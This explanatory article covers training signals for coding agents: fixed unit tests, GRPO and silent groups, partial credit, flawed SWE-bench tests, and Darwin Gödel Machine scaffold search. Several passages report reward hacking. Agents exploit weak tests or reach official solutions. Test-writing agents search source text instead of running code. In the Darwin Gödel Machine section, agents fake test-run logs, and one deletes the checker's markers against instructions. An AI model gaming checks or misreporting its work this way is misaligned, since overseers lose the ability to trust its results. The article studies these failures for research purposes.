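# Training signals for self-improving coding agents: fixed tests and evolving opponents

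## How coding agents learn from tests and from opponents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run a software project's code over many steps. Developers improve an agent by letting it attempt tasks, finding out which attempts went better, and changing the agent to make better attempts more common. The training signal is whatever determines which attempts were better. It is usually a set of fixed tests, which are small checking programs written before training begins and left unchanged as the agent improves. A smaller line of research replaces these tests with an opponent that improves alongside the agent, such as a rival program that competes with the agent's code or a second model that plants bugs for the agent to repair.

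### Agents, scaffolds and unit tests

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent through the program around it, the scaffold (some authors write "harness"), which supplies instructions, tools and a loop to act in. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called only once.

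Scaffolds can be very simple. The one in *CodeClash* (2025), by Yang, Lieret and colleagues, gives the model only a command line. At each turn, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the terminal output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first command to the final state of the code.

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and reports pass or fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a real bug from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks that usernames contain only permitted characters, but the check accepted a name with an invisible line break at the end. The search pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with a stricter end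 marker. A unit test for this bug gives the checker a name with a trailing line break and passes only if the checker rejects it, so it fails on the old code and passes on the new. The result does not depend on how the programmer made the repair, and it does not measure whether the new code is fast, tidy or easy to maintain.

### The SWE-bench tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned bugs like this one into a standard benchmark for language models. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task in which the model receives the repository (the project's complete code and files) and the text of the issue, and must change the code without seeing the tests.

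The task then counts as solved only if every test in two groups passes. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass afterward, which guards against repairs that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

This rule discards information about how a change failed. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the unsuccessful changes into five outcomes, ranging from resolving the issue but breaking other behaviour to resolving nothing and making the code worse, and all five score zero. How much information is lost depends on the model. Most of the unsuccessful changes in 2023 did not make any fail-to-pass tests pass, so there was little partial success to record. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

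Much of the research on self-improving agents uses two successors to SWE-bench as external benchmarks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and keeping 500 that seemed fair and clear. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Solutions are still graded with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

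Both measures are flawed. In February 2026, when the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 81%, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task required a specific function name that the issue never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. Because the audit focused on tasks the model had trouble with, the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is presumably lower, but those already found make up about a sixth of the 500. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which suggests that this material was in the models' training data.

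OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Faulty tests matter less when judging a training method, because they lower a model's score both before and after training. The difference between the two scores is therefore easier to trust than either score. Memorised solutions are a bigger problem, since training might only make a model better at reproducing them.

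### Two meanings of self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for two quite different procedures. In the first, reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The second leaves the weights fixed and searches for better versions of something outside the model, either a program or the model's own scaffold, including its prompts and tools. The model proposes changed versions, a scoring procedure runs each one, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes.

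The conclusions a result supports depend on whether the method updates the model's weights, changes its scaffold, or searches for a better program. Weight updates stay with the model wherever it is used, whether they help or harm. Scaffold changes are stored in ordinary text files, so a person can read and undo them. A program search may produce an excellent program without making the agent any more capable.

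Both procedures depend on a score. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and add that "better" is meaningful only relative to some evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. The evaluator determines which attempts reinforcement learning makes more likely and which programs a search keeps.

### Reinforcement learning from test results

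The training loop is short:

1. The trainer picks a task and runs the current model on it several times. Chance enters into the model's choice of words, so the rollouts differ.
2. The tests run on the code that each rollout leaves behind.
3. Each rollout receives a reward, a single number. With a binary reward this is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training method adjusts the weights so that the text and commands in the better rollouts become more probable, and those in the worse rollouts less so.
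5. The slightly changed model goes on to the next task.

No one ever shows the model a correct solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At each of 10,400 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For programming problems, the reward came from predefined test cases. They avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, models learn to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Evaluating attempts at tasks involving whole repositories took so long that they did little reinforcement learning on them, and they saw no large gain on software-engineering benchmarks over the model they had started from.

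Step 4 leaves open what counts as a better rollout. A reward of 1 means little on a task that the model nearly always solves, and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. An older method, PPO, handles this by training an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which takes the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, together with the attempt in question, as the expectation. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

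Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose an agent attempts the Django repair four times and two of the attempts pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

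If only one attempt had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success therefore gets more weight when it is rare, though the whole update is a little smaller. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove why in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one task equals the contrast between its passing and failing rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is largest when passes and failures are equally common, and it is zero when all the rewards are the same.

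In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent issues thirty commands to fix a bug and the tests pass, all thirty become more probable, including any that were pointless. Only comparison over many rollouts can separate the useful commands from the pointless ones.

### Self-play, in board games and in code

An even split between success and failure is hard to maintain with fixed tasks, because the model improves while the tasks stay the same. Self-play avoids this problem in board games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi and learned from the results of games against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so wins and losses stayed roughly balanced. AlphaZero did not use GRPO, but Bay and Yearick's formula would favour an opponent of equal strength.

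This kind of training is called self-play. In work on language models, the opponent can be the same model, an earlier copy of it, or another model trained alongside it. The term also covers two arrangements that work quite differently.

In a symmetric contest such as chess, both sides play the same game under the same rules. A code arena is an environment that holds this kind of contest between programs, running several against one another and reporting which one won. In CodeClash, language models write programs that play poker, tank combat and similar games, and revise them between rounds.

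In the proposer-solver form, one side sets tasks and the other attempts them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a single model does both, planting bugs in real repositories and then repairing them.

In the proposer-solver form, the supply of tasks evolves, but the solver still gets a pass or a fail from tests. This differs from an arena, where the result of the match replaces the tests. Evolving the tasks creates some work that chess does not require. Each new task has to be checked to confirm that it makes sense, and the proposer needs its own reward, because otherwise nothing discourages it from proposing trivial or impossible tasks. Wei and colleagues base that reward partly on the solve rate, the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed completely.

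### Does an evolving opponent give a better signal?

Yang and colleagues make the boldest case for opponents. Two of them, John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, had earlier led the work on SWE-bench. They argue that unit tests give only binary feedback and are of no further use once the code passes them, while an arena with constantly evolving opponents "provides a perpetual learning signal that doesn't saturate". A signal saturates when it no longer separates better attempts from worse ones. The paper's experiments compare existing models, and Yang and colleagues offer the arena to others as a place to train. Their claim is therefore best read as a conjecture, and it combines questions that could have different answers.

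A test suite cannot distinguish between two programs that pass every test, but a match between them can still produce a winner. In that respect, matches give a finer signal than tests. However, a single match also has only two outcomes (setting draws aside), and in a game with an element of luck the worse program will sometimes win. Finer information has to come from the winning margin or from the win rate over many matches, and running many matches takes more computing time. Tests can also yield more than one bit if the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Comparisons between the two methods should therefore look at the reward that each experiment actually computed.

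Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests how quickly models can use up a fixed set of tasks. An opponent that keeps improving avoids this problem, but the training signal can still fail in other ways. One side may become so strong that it wins every match, making the results as uniform as those of a test suite that every solution passes. Or the two sides may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. Both sides would then keep winning and losing without getting better. Measuring progress against a held-out benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or opponents kept out of training, can detect this.

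Skills learned in a game may not carry over to ordinary software work. A model could become very good at writing programs for tank combat and no better at repairing Django. Wei and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter, and who could learn every intricacy of the language yet miss most of what real codebases contain. Evidence of transfer has to come from tasks outside the game, commonly SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, though both have faults. A higher score after training is some evidence, but almost any additional coding practice might have raised it. The score is much more informative when compared with that of a second model that began from the same weights and trained for as long on fixed tests.

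## Unit tests as the reward: when pass or fail stops teaching

A coding agent trained with GRPO learns from a task only when some of its attempts pass the tests and others fail. Bay and Yearick call a group of attempts at a task silent when all of them receive the same reward, because the group then leaves the weights unchanged. Silent groups become more common as the agent masters a fixed set of tasks.

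### How often a group is silent

Let p be the solve rate on a task and G the number of rollouts in the group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts and a solve rate of 50%, this comes to 1/256 + 1/256, or about 0.8%. The share of silent groups rises steeply toward either end:

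| Solve rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A task that the agent almost never solves is therefore as uninformative as one it almost always solves. Training raises solve rates, so a task might start at 5%, where two groups in three give no signal, become informative as the rate climbs, and stop being informative as the rate nears 100%. With groups of eight, most groups contain both passes and failures only while the solve rate is between about 8% and 92%.

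Larger groups widen that range, but they take a lot of compute for coding agents. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly modest set-up that makes eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per training step, which may require running 512 software environments at once. A training run takes six to eight days. Raising the group size to 64 would require eight times as many attempts, and a task with a 99% solve rate would still provide no training signal more than half the time, because all 64 attempts would pass.

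Most of the measurements come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 problems, using the solve rates of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. On 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts had all succeeded or all failed. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged an actual training run with groups of eight, in which the silent share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The formula uses only passes and failures, so it also applies to code, though the proportions will depend on the model and the tasks.

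The problem can be hard to see on the usual training charts, because the average reward is highest when the training signal is disappearing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends recording the share of silent groups from the first training step.

### Replacing silent groups

The usual remedy is to discard groups whose answers all pass or all fail, and draw others. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this as "dynamic sampling". The researchers had noticed that the number of problems with only correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer problems in each batch affected the weights. Their method keeps drawing problems and generating answers until it fills the batch with groups that have at least one success and one failure.

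A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single step, but because dynamic sampling was added last, the result does not show how much it would have contributed alone.

Developers now use the same idea for coding agents. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training system that drops groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that, before training starts, Alibaba's Qwen team removes tasks that are too easy or too hard.

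Filtering out groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail keeps them from diluting the update, but it does not recover the computing time already spent on them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) makes this point about DAPO, which discards a group only after all its rollouts have finished. By the formula, if every task in the pool has a 95% solve rate, the trainer must run about three groups of eight to find a mixed one. At 99% it must run about 13 groups (104 rollouts), at 99.9% about 125 groups (1,000 rollouts), and at 100% it never finds one.

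The few failures in a mastered pool may also be poor training data. A typical mixed group there has seven passes and one failure, which gives the failure an advantage of −2.65 and each pass +0.38. If the failure came from an unreliable test, such as one that depends on timing, the strongest push in that group would be against a correct program. Filtering makes these false failures a larger share of the training data because it removes the groups in which every program passed.

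Some researchers try to get more out of solved problems instead of replacing them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model from the opening of a failed attempt, so it has to recover from a mistake. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also makes solved problems informative again, and it keeps adding newly saturated ones, of which there were another 443 by step 80. Over those 80 steps, the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. Both methods keep a pool of problems useful for longer, though the evidence is again from mathematics.

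Even a steady supply of mixed groups does not guarantee useful learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the same mathematics problems. The model's success rate on these problems kept rising after its success rate on unseen problems had levelled off. The rewards still separated better attempts from worse ones, but the model was only becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve.

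### Does partial credit help?

When pass-or-fail scoring gives every attempt in a group the same reward, and so no training signal, partial credit may help, but only on tasks the model cannot yet solve. A pass-rate reward, the fraction of tests passed, can give different rewards to attempts that all fail. It makes no difference on a mastered task, because a program that passes every test gets 1 under either scheme.

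Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether a pass-rate reward helps there. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. They used GRPO with all three models and, with one of them, also RLOO, a related method that compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

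The table shows results on 403 held-out problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
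| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made no consistent difference to pass@1, and pass@16 was slightly lower with it in all four comparisons. In the first row, the model solved 231 of the 403 problems at least once after training on binary rewards, and 224 after training on pass rates. These results are weak evidence that binary rewards are better, but quite good evidence that partial credit did not raise final performance. Partial credit did speed up early training in the first comparison, but the advantage faded later and was weaker with RLOO.

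The model also solved nearly the same problems under the two rewards. On the training set, the outcomes agreed for 97% of tasks. The model solved 2,650 tasks under both rewards, failed 774 under both, and had different outcomes on 97. Agreement on the test set was 94%. This suggests that partial credit did not enable the model to solve a class of harder problems.

Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to difficult tests, and using pass rates for the first 256 steps before switching to binary rewards. Neither refinement consistently beat plain binary rewards.

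### Why finer scores did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the scores were not much finer in practice because programs tended to pass all the tests or none. Among groups that were not silent, 77.5% contained three or more different rewards, and 47.2% of the attempts in those groups scored between 0 and 1.

The problem was the direction of the updates. An experiment measured this on an early version of the model, using 392 tasks where none of the model's 16 attempts fully passed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could supply a correct program. The experiment applied one small GRPO update from the pass-rate rewards, then checked whether the model had become more likely to write the correct program.

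When the group contained no correct program, an update with partial credit barely changed the probability of the correct program. A binary reward produces no update in that case, so partial credit was only slightly better in the situation where it was supposed to help. After a rewritten copy of the correct program was added to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised that probability with either reward.

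They examined each attempt and found that some pushed the model toward the correct program and others pushed it away, so the effects largely cancelled. One example asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another was closer to a workable solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. In a group of these two, GRPO would give the unworkable approach an advantage of +1 and the more promising one −1, whatever their exact pass rates.

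To see how common this is, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each wrong program with the correct one and sort the errors. They counted programs with small, fixable mistakes as helpful, and those with an unsuitable method or a solution fitted to the tests as harmful. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both types, and in 36.5% of those, the best-scoring harmful program scored higher than the best-scoring helpful one.

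They also found that in 57.4% of all 392 tasks, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage. This conflict is real, but its frequency is uncertain because the second figure depends a good deal on the judge. When they varied the instructions and used GPT-5.4 as a second judge, that figure fell as low as 21.5%, while the first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%.

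Li and colleagues studied short Python programs for competition problems and left software agents to future work. Partial credit may well do worse in whole repositories. On a task like the median one in SWE-bench, with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that changed nothing would receive a reward of 0.98, while one that fixed the bug but made two other tests fail would receive 0.96. The trainer could give credit only for the tests that originally failed, but with a single such test the reward is binary again.

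Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 gets finer scores from a grading agent instead of from test counts. The grader compares the solutions in a group and gives different credit to those that pass, depending on their quality and how the coding agent reached them. Grading uses 12.7% of the compute for the larger model's reinforcement learning. Since the system also removes groups in which every attempt passes, the grader mainly adds detail to groups that were already informative. It also makes a model's judgment part of the reward again, which brings back the risk of reward hacking that Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

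### Tests that reject correct programs

In practice, tests sometimes pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones, which the discussion so far has ignored. The two kinds of error affect training differently.

In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CodeContests, a popular training set of competition problems. Contest sites keep their official tests private, so CodeContests includes many tests made by altering existing inputs. An altered input can break a problem's rules, for example by containing a loop in a graph that is supposed to have none. Wang and colleagues wrote programs to check such rules and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were valid.

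They then ran the tests on 1.72 million programs that contest sites had marked as right or wrong. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they checked, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The causes included invalid inputs and tests that accepted only one answer to problems with many correct answers.

The replacement tests come from two language-model agents. One writes a program that generates test inputs, including awkward cases and very large ones. The other writes a program that checks the inputs against the problem's rules, and sends errors back for correction. Custom checkers handle problems with several correct answers. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with the new tests instead of the old ones raised its success rate on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and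 from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

These gains are surprisingly small given how bad the old tests were, probably because tests that reject every program produce silent groups. Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO, which discards those groups, so the broken problems wasted computing time but seldom pushed the model in the wrong direction. Tests that reject only some correct programs do more harm, because they reward one correct solution and penalise another.

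Repository tests often have this second fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-Bench Pro that changed 102 of the 119 public tasks, out of 731, that had been publicly reported as having problems. In 75 of the changed tasks, the tests required details the task had never specified, such as an exact string or the order of the results. An agent trained on such tasks may learn to guess the original programmer's habits, which is of little use elsewhere.

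### Tests that accept wrong programs

SWE-bench checks a change by running the test files that the original programmer edited when fixing the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a different fix could affect. A change can therefore pass and still break a feature those files don't test.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) measured how often incorrect changes pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The method first adds tests for code that the existing tests never reach. It then generates plausible but wrong fixes and writes tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. The changes came from 30 leading submissions, all of which changed rank under the stronger tests.

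Stronger tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the official repair. They revised or removed those tests. The 20% figure is accurate only if the remaining tests are fair, but even half that rate would matter for training. If a training pool had tests of similar quality, a sizeable minority of its positive rewards would go to programs that do not work.

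Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it searches for whatever passes. A program might handle only the expected test cases, or an agent might find a way to obtain the official solution or interfere with how the tests run. These shortcuts have the greatest effect on tasks the agent cannot yet solve properly. If seven attempts fail and one passes by a shortcut, the group now provides a training signal. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65, and dynamic sampling keeps the group in the batch.

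Models also take shortcuts when they write the tests. In SWE-Universe, an agent writes a test script for each task, and the script must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. Some agents met this condition by searching the source files for the text of the repair, without running the program. When Chen and colleagues at Alibaba tried Claude Opus 4.5 in this role, 85.0% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 77.8% did so without this kind of shortcut. SWE-Universe therefore checks each script while the agent is still working and rejects those that do not run the code.

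Another response is to keep improving the tests during training. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write tests that expose errors in the first model's programs.

### The case for fixed tests

Despite these faults, fixed tests have advantages that would be hard to get from an evolving opponent. They need few computing resources. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, each environment reserves less than a tenth of a processor core and about 300 megabytes of memory. The result does not depend on another model's evaluation. It also means the same thing throughout training, so a developer can compare the first version of an agent with the last, or with someone else's agent. The meaning of a 60% win rate, by contrast, changes as the opponent changes.

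The pool of tasks can also grow while the tests for each task stay fixed. An early training collection, SWE-Gym, had 2,438 tasks from real repositories. SWE-smith planted bugs in existing code to create 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). SWE-rebench automated the collection of real issues and reached about 21,300 tasks. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), works across programming languages, and its release includes more than 120,000 tasks with descriptions generated from the original pull requests.

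SWE-Universe is larger still. Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests from five years of public development and narrowed them to about a million candidates. From these and additional pull requests without a linked issue, they built 807,693 working tasks from 52,960 repositories. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on these tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark covering several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

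Other results from 2026 also show that fixed tests can still train strong agents. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual rising over a run that used about 120,000 environments. The company's later MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, during a reinforcement-learning run that cost $2.6 million and covered several kinds of task.

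It is harder to say how much of this comes from the size of the pool, because a model that works through more environments also trains for longer. Small pools can also work. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports gains on outside benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, from binary rewards on only 5,545 tasks, with 32 attempts at each.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *daVinci-Env*, although their models learned by imitating successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning. They built 45,320 environments, called OpenSWE, and compared them with SWE-rebench using the same models and evaluation. With one common scaffold, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on OpenSWE, against 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 2.6 points.

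Scores also kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sign of levelling off. This trend is encouraging, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total amount of training by the same factor.

Most environments in a large pool may be of little use to a particular model. Fu and colleagues had a strong model attempt every environment four times and kept only the successful attempts at tasks it had solved once or twice. This left about 9,000 of the 45,320 environments. Building the full set cost $891,000, and the attempts and selection cost another $576,000, for a total of roughly $160 per environment kept. Training MiMo-V2.6 uses 1,568 tasks per step. At that rate, 9,000 tasks would last less than six steps without repeats, and all of SWE-Universe would last about 515.

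The selection also goes out of date. A stronger model would solve some of those 9,000 tasks every time, and the developer would have to run another round of attempts to find out which. New pull requests keep arriving, but their difficulty depends on what human programmers happened to be fixing, not on the agent's ability. Self-play tries to match difficulty to ability by having a model set the tasks, but groups of attempts still give no training signal when that model misjudges the difficulty.

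## Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve: searching against a fixed score

A single coding task returns a pass or a fail, but the average over many tasks is a graded score. If one version of an agent solves 20% of a benchmark and another solves 50%, the second is usually a better starting point for further changes. Other problems give a finer score directly, such as a program's running time. Several systems use scores like these to search for better agents or programs, and their results show how far improvement can go without an opponent.

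### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold but not the weights of its underlying model. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical coding agent, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead (Zhang, Hu et al., *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

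They began with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. The search then repeated five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
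4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves more than 40% of these and ranks in the top two attempts a further 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent in step 1 is random, with the odds for each agent proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

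An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are nearly equally likely to be chosen. The search therefore keeps returning to agents other than the current best. This mattered because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

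### What the search gained

Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided its search on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks. The best agents found by the search could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose between them.

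On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. More likely, the search picked the highest of many noisy scores, and part of the winner's lead was luck. If the tasks are a random sample, the score of an agent with a true solve rate of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. Averaging many passes and failures produces a graded score, but small differences in that score are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

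Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

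Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit became the basis for all later ones. Self-modification mattered less, since the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench when the starting agent made every edit, compared with 30 for the full method. Improved agents seem to have been better editors, though. In the full method, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing.

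The SWE-bench result for the full method comes from one run, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison does not control for spending. The Polyglot evidence is stronger because it comes from three runs of the full method, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

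### Do the changes help elsewhere?

Some of the improvements that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench carry over to another benchmark and to other models. The agent it found on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent selected on Polyglot. Replacing the starting scaffold with the improved one also raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini.

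The agent found on Polyglot transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, its scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of general improvement, but gains of about one point could easily be noise. The difference may be because SWE-bench tasks often require edits to several files in a large repository, where an editor that overwrites whole files is a serious handicap, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing a solution in a single file.

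### An agent that removed the evidence

The agents sometimes wrote false logs of successful test runs without having run any tests. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent could then read its own false log and conclude that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with a separate search that scored agents on using tools rather than imitating tool use. The software added special markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations and up to one more for using real tools, for a maximum score of 2.

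One line of agents scored 1.67 through real changes, such as removing false tool calls from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits by deleting the code that wrote the markers, which left the checker with nothing to find. The agent did this despite instructions to leave the markers alone, and it could not see the checking code. This kind of cheating was more common in runs where agents could see that code.

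The agent could game the score because it depended on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Keeping the evaluator entirely outside the agent's code would close this loophole. The SWE-bench runs had another, since the model that proposed improvements saw the benchmark's hidden tests and could have passed the answers on to the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no solutions written for specific tests. The large gains on Polyglot also suggest that the agent had not simply memorised SWE-bench.

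### Rating an agent by its descendants

DGM assumes that an agent good at benchmark tasks will also be good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that it was only weakly true. Their alternative, HGM, chooses parents by the results of an agent's whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It adds up the family's passes and failures:

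family score = passes by the agent and its descendants / all their attempts

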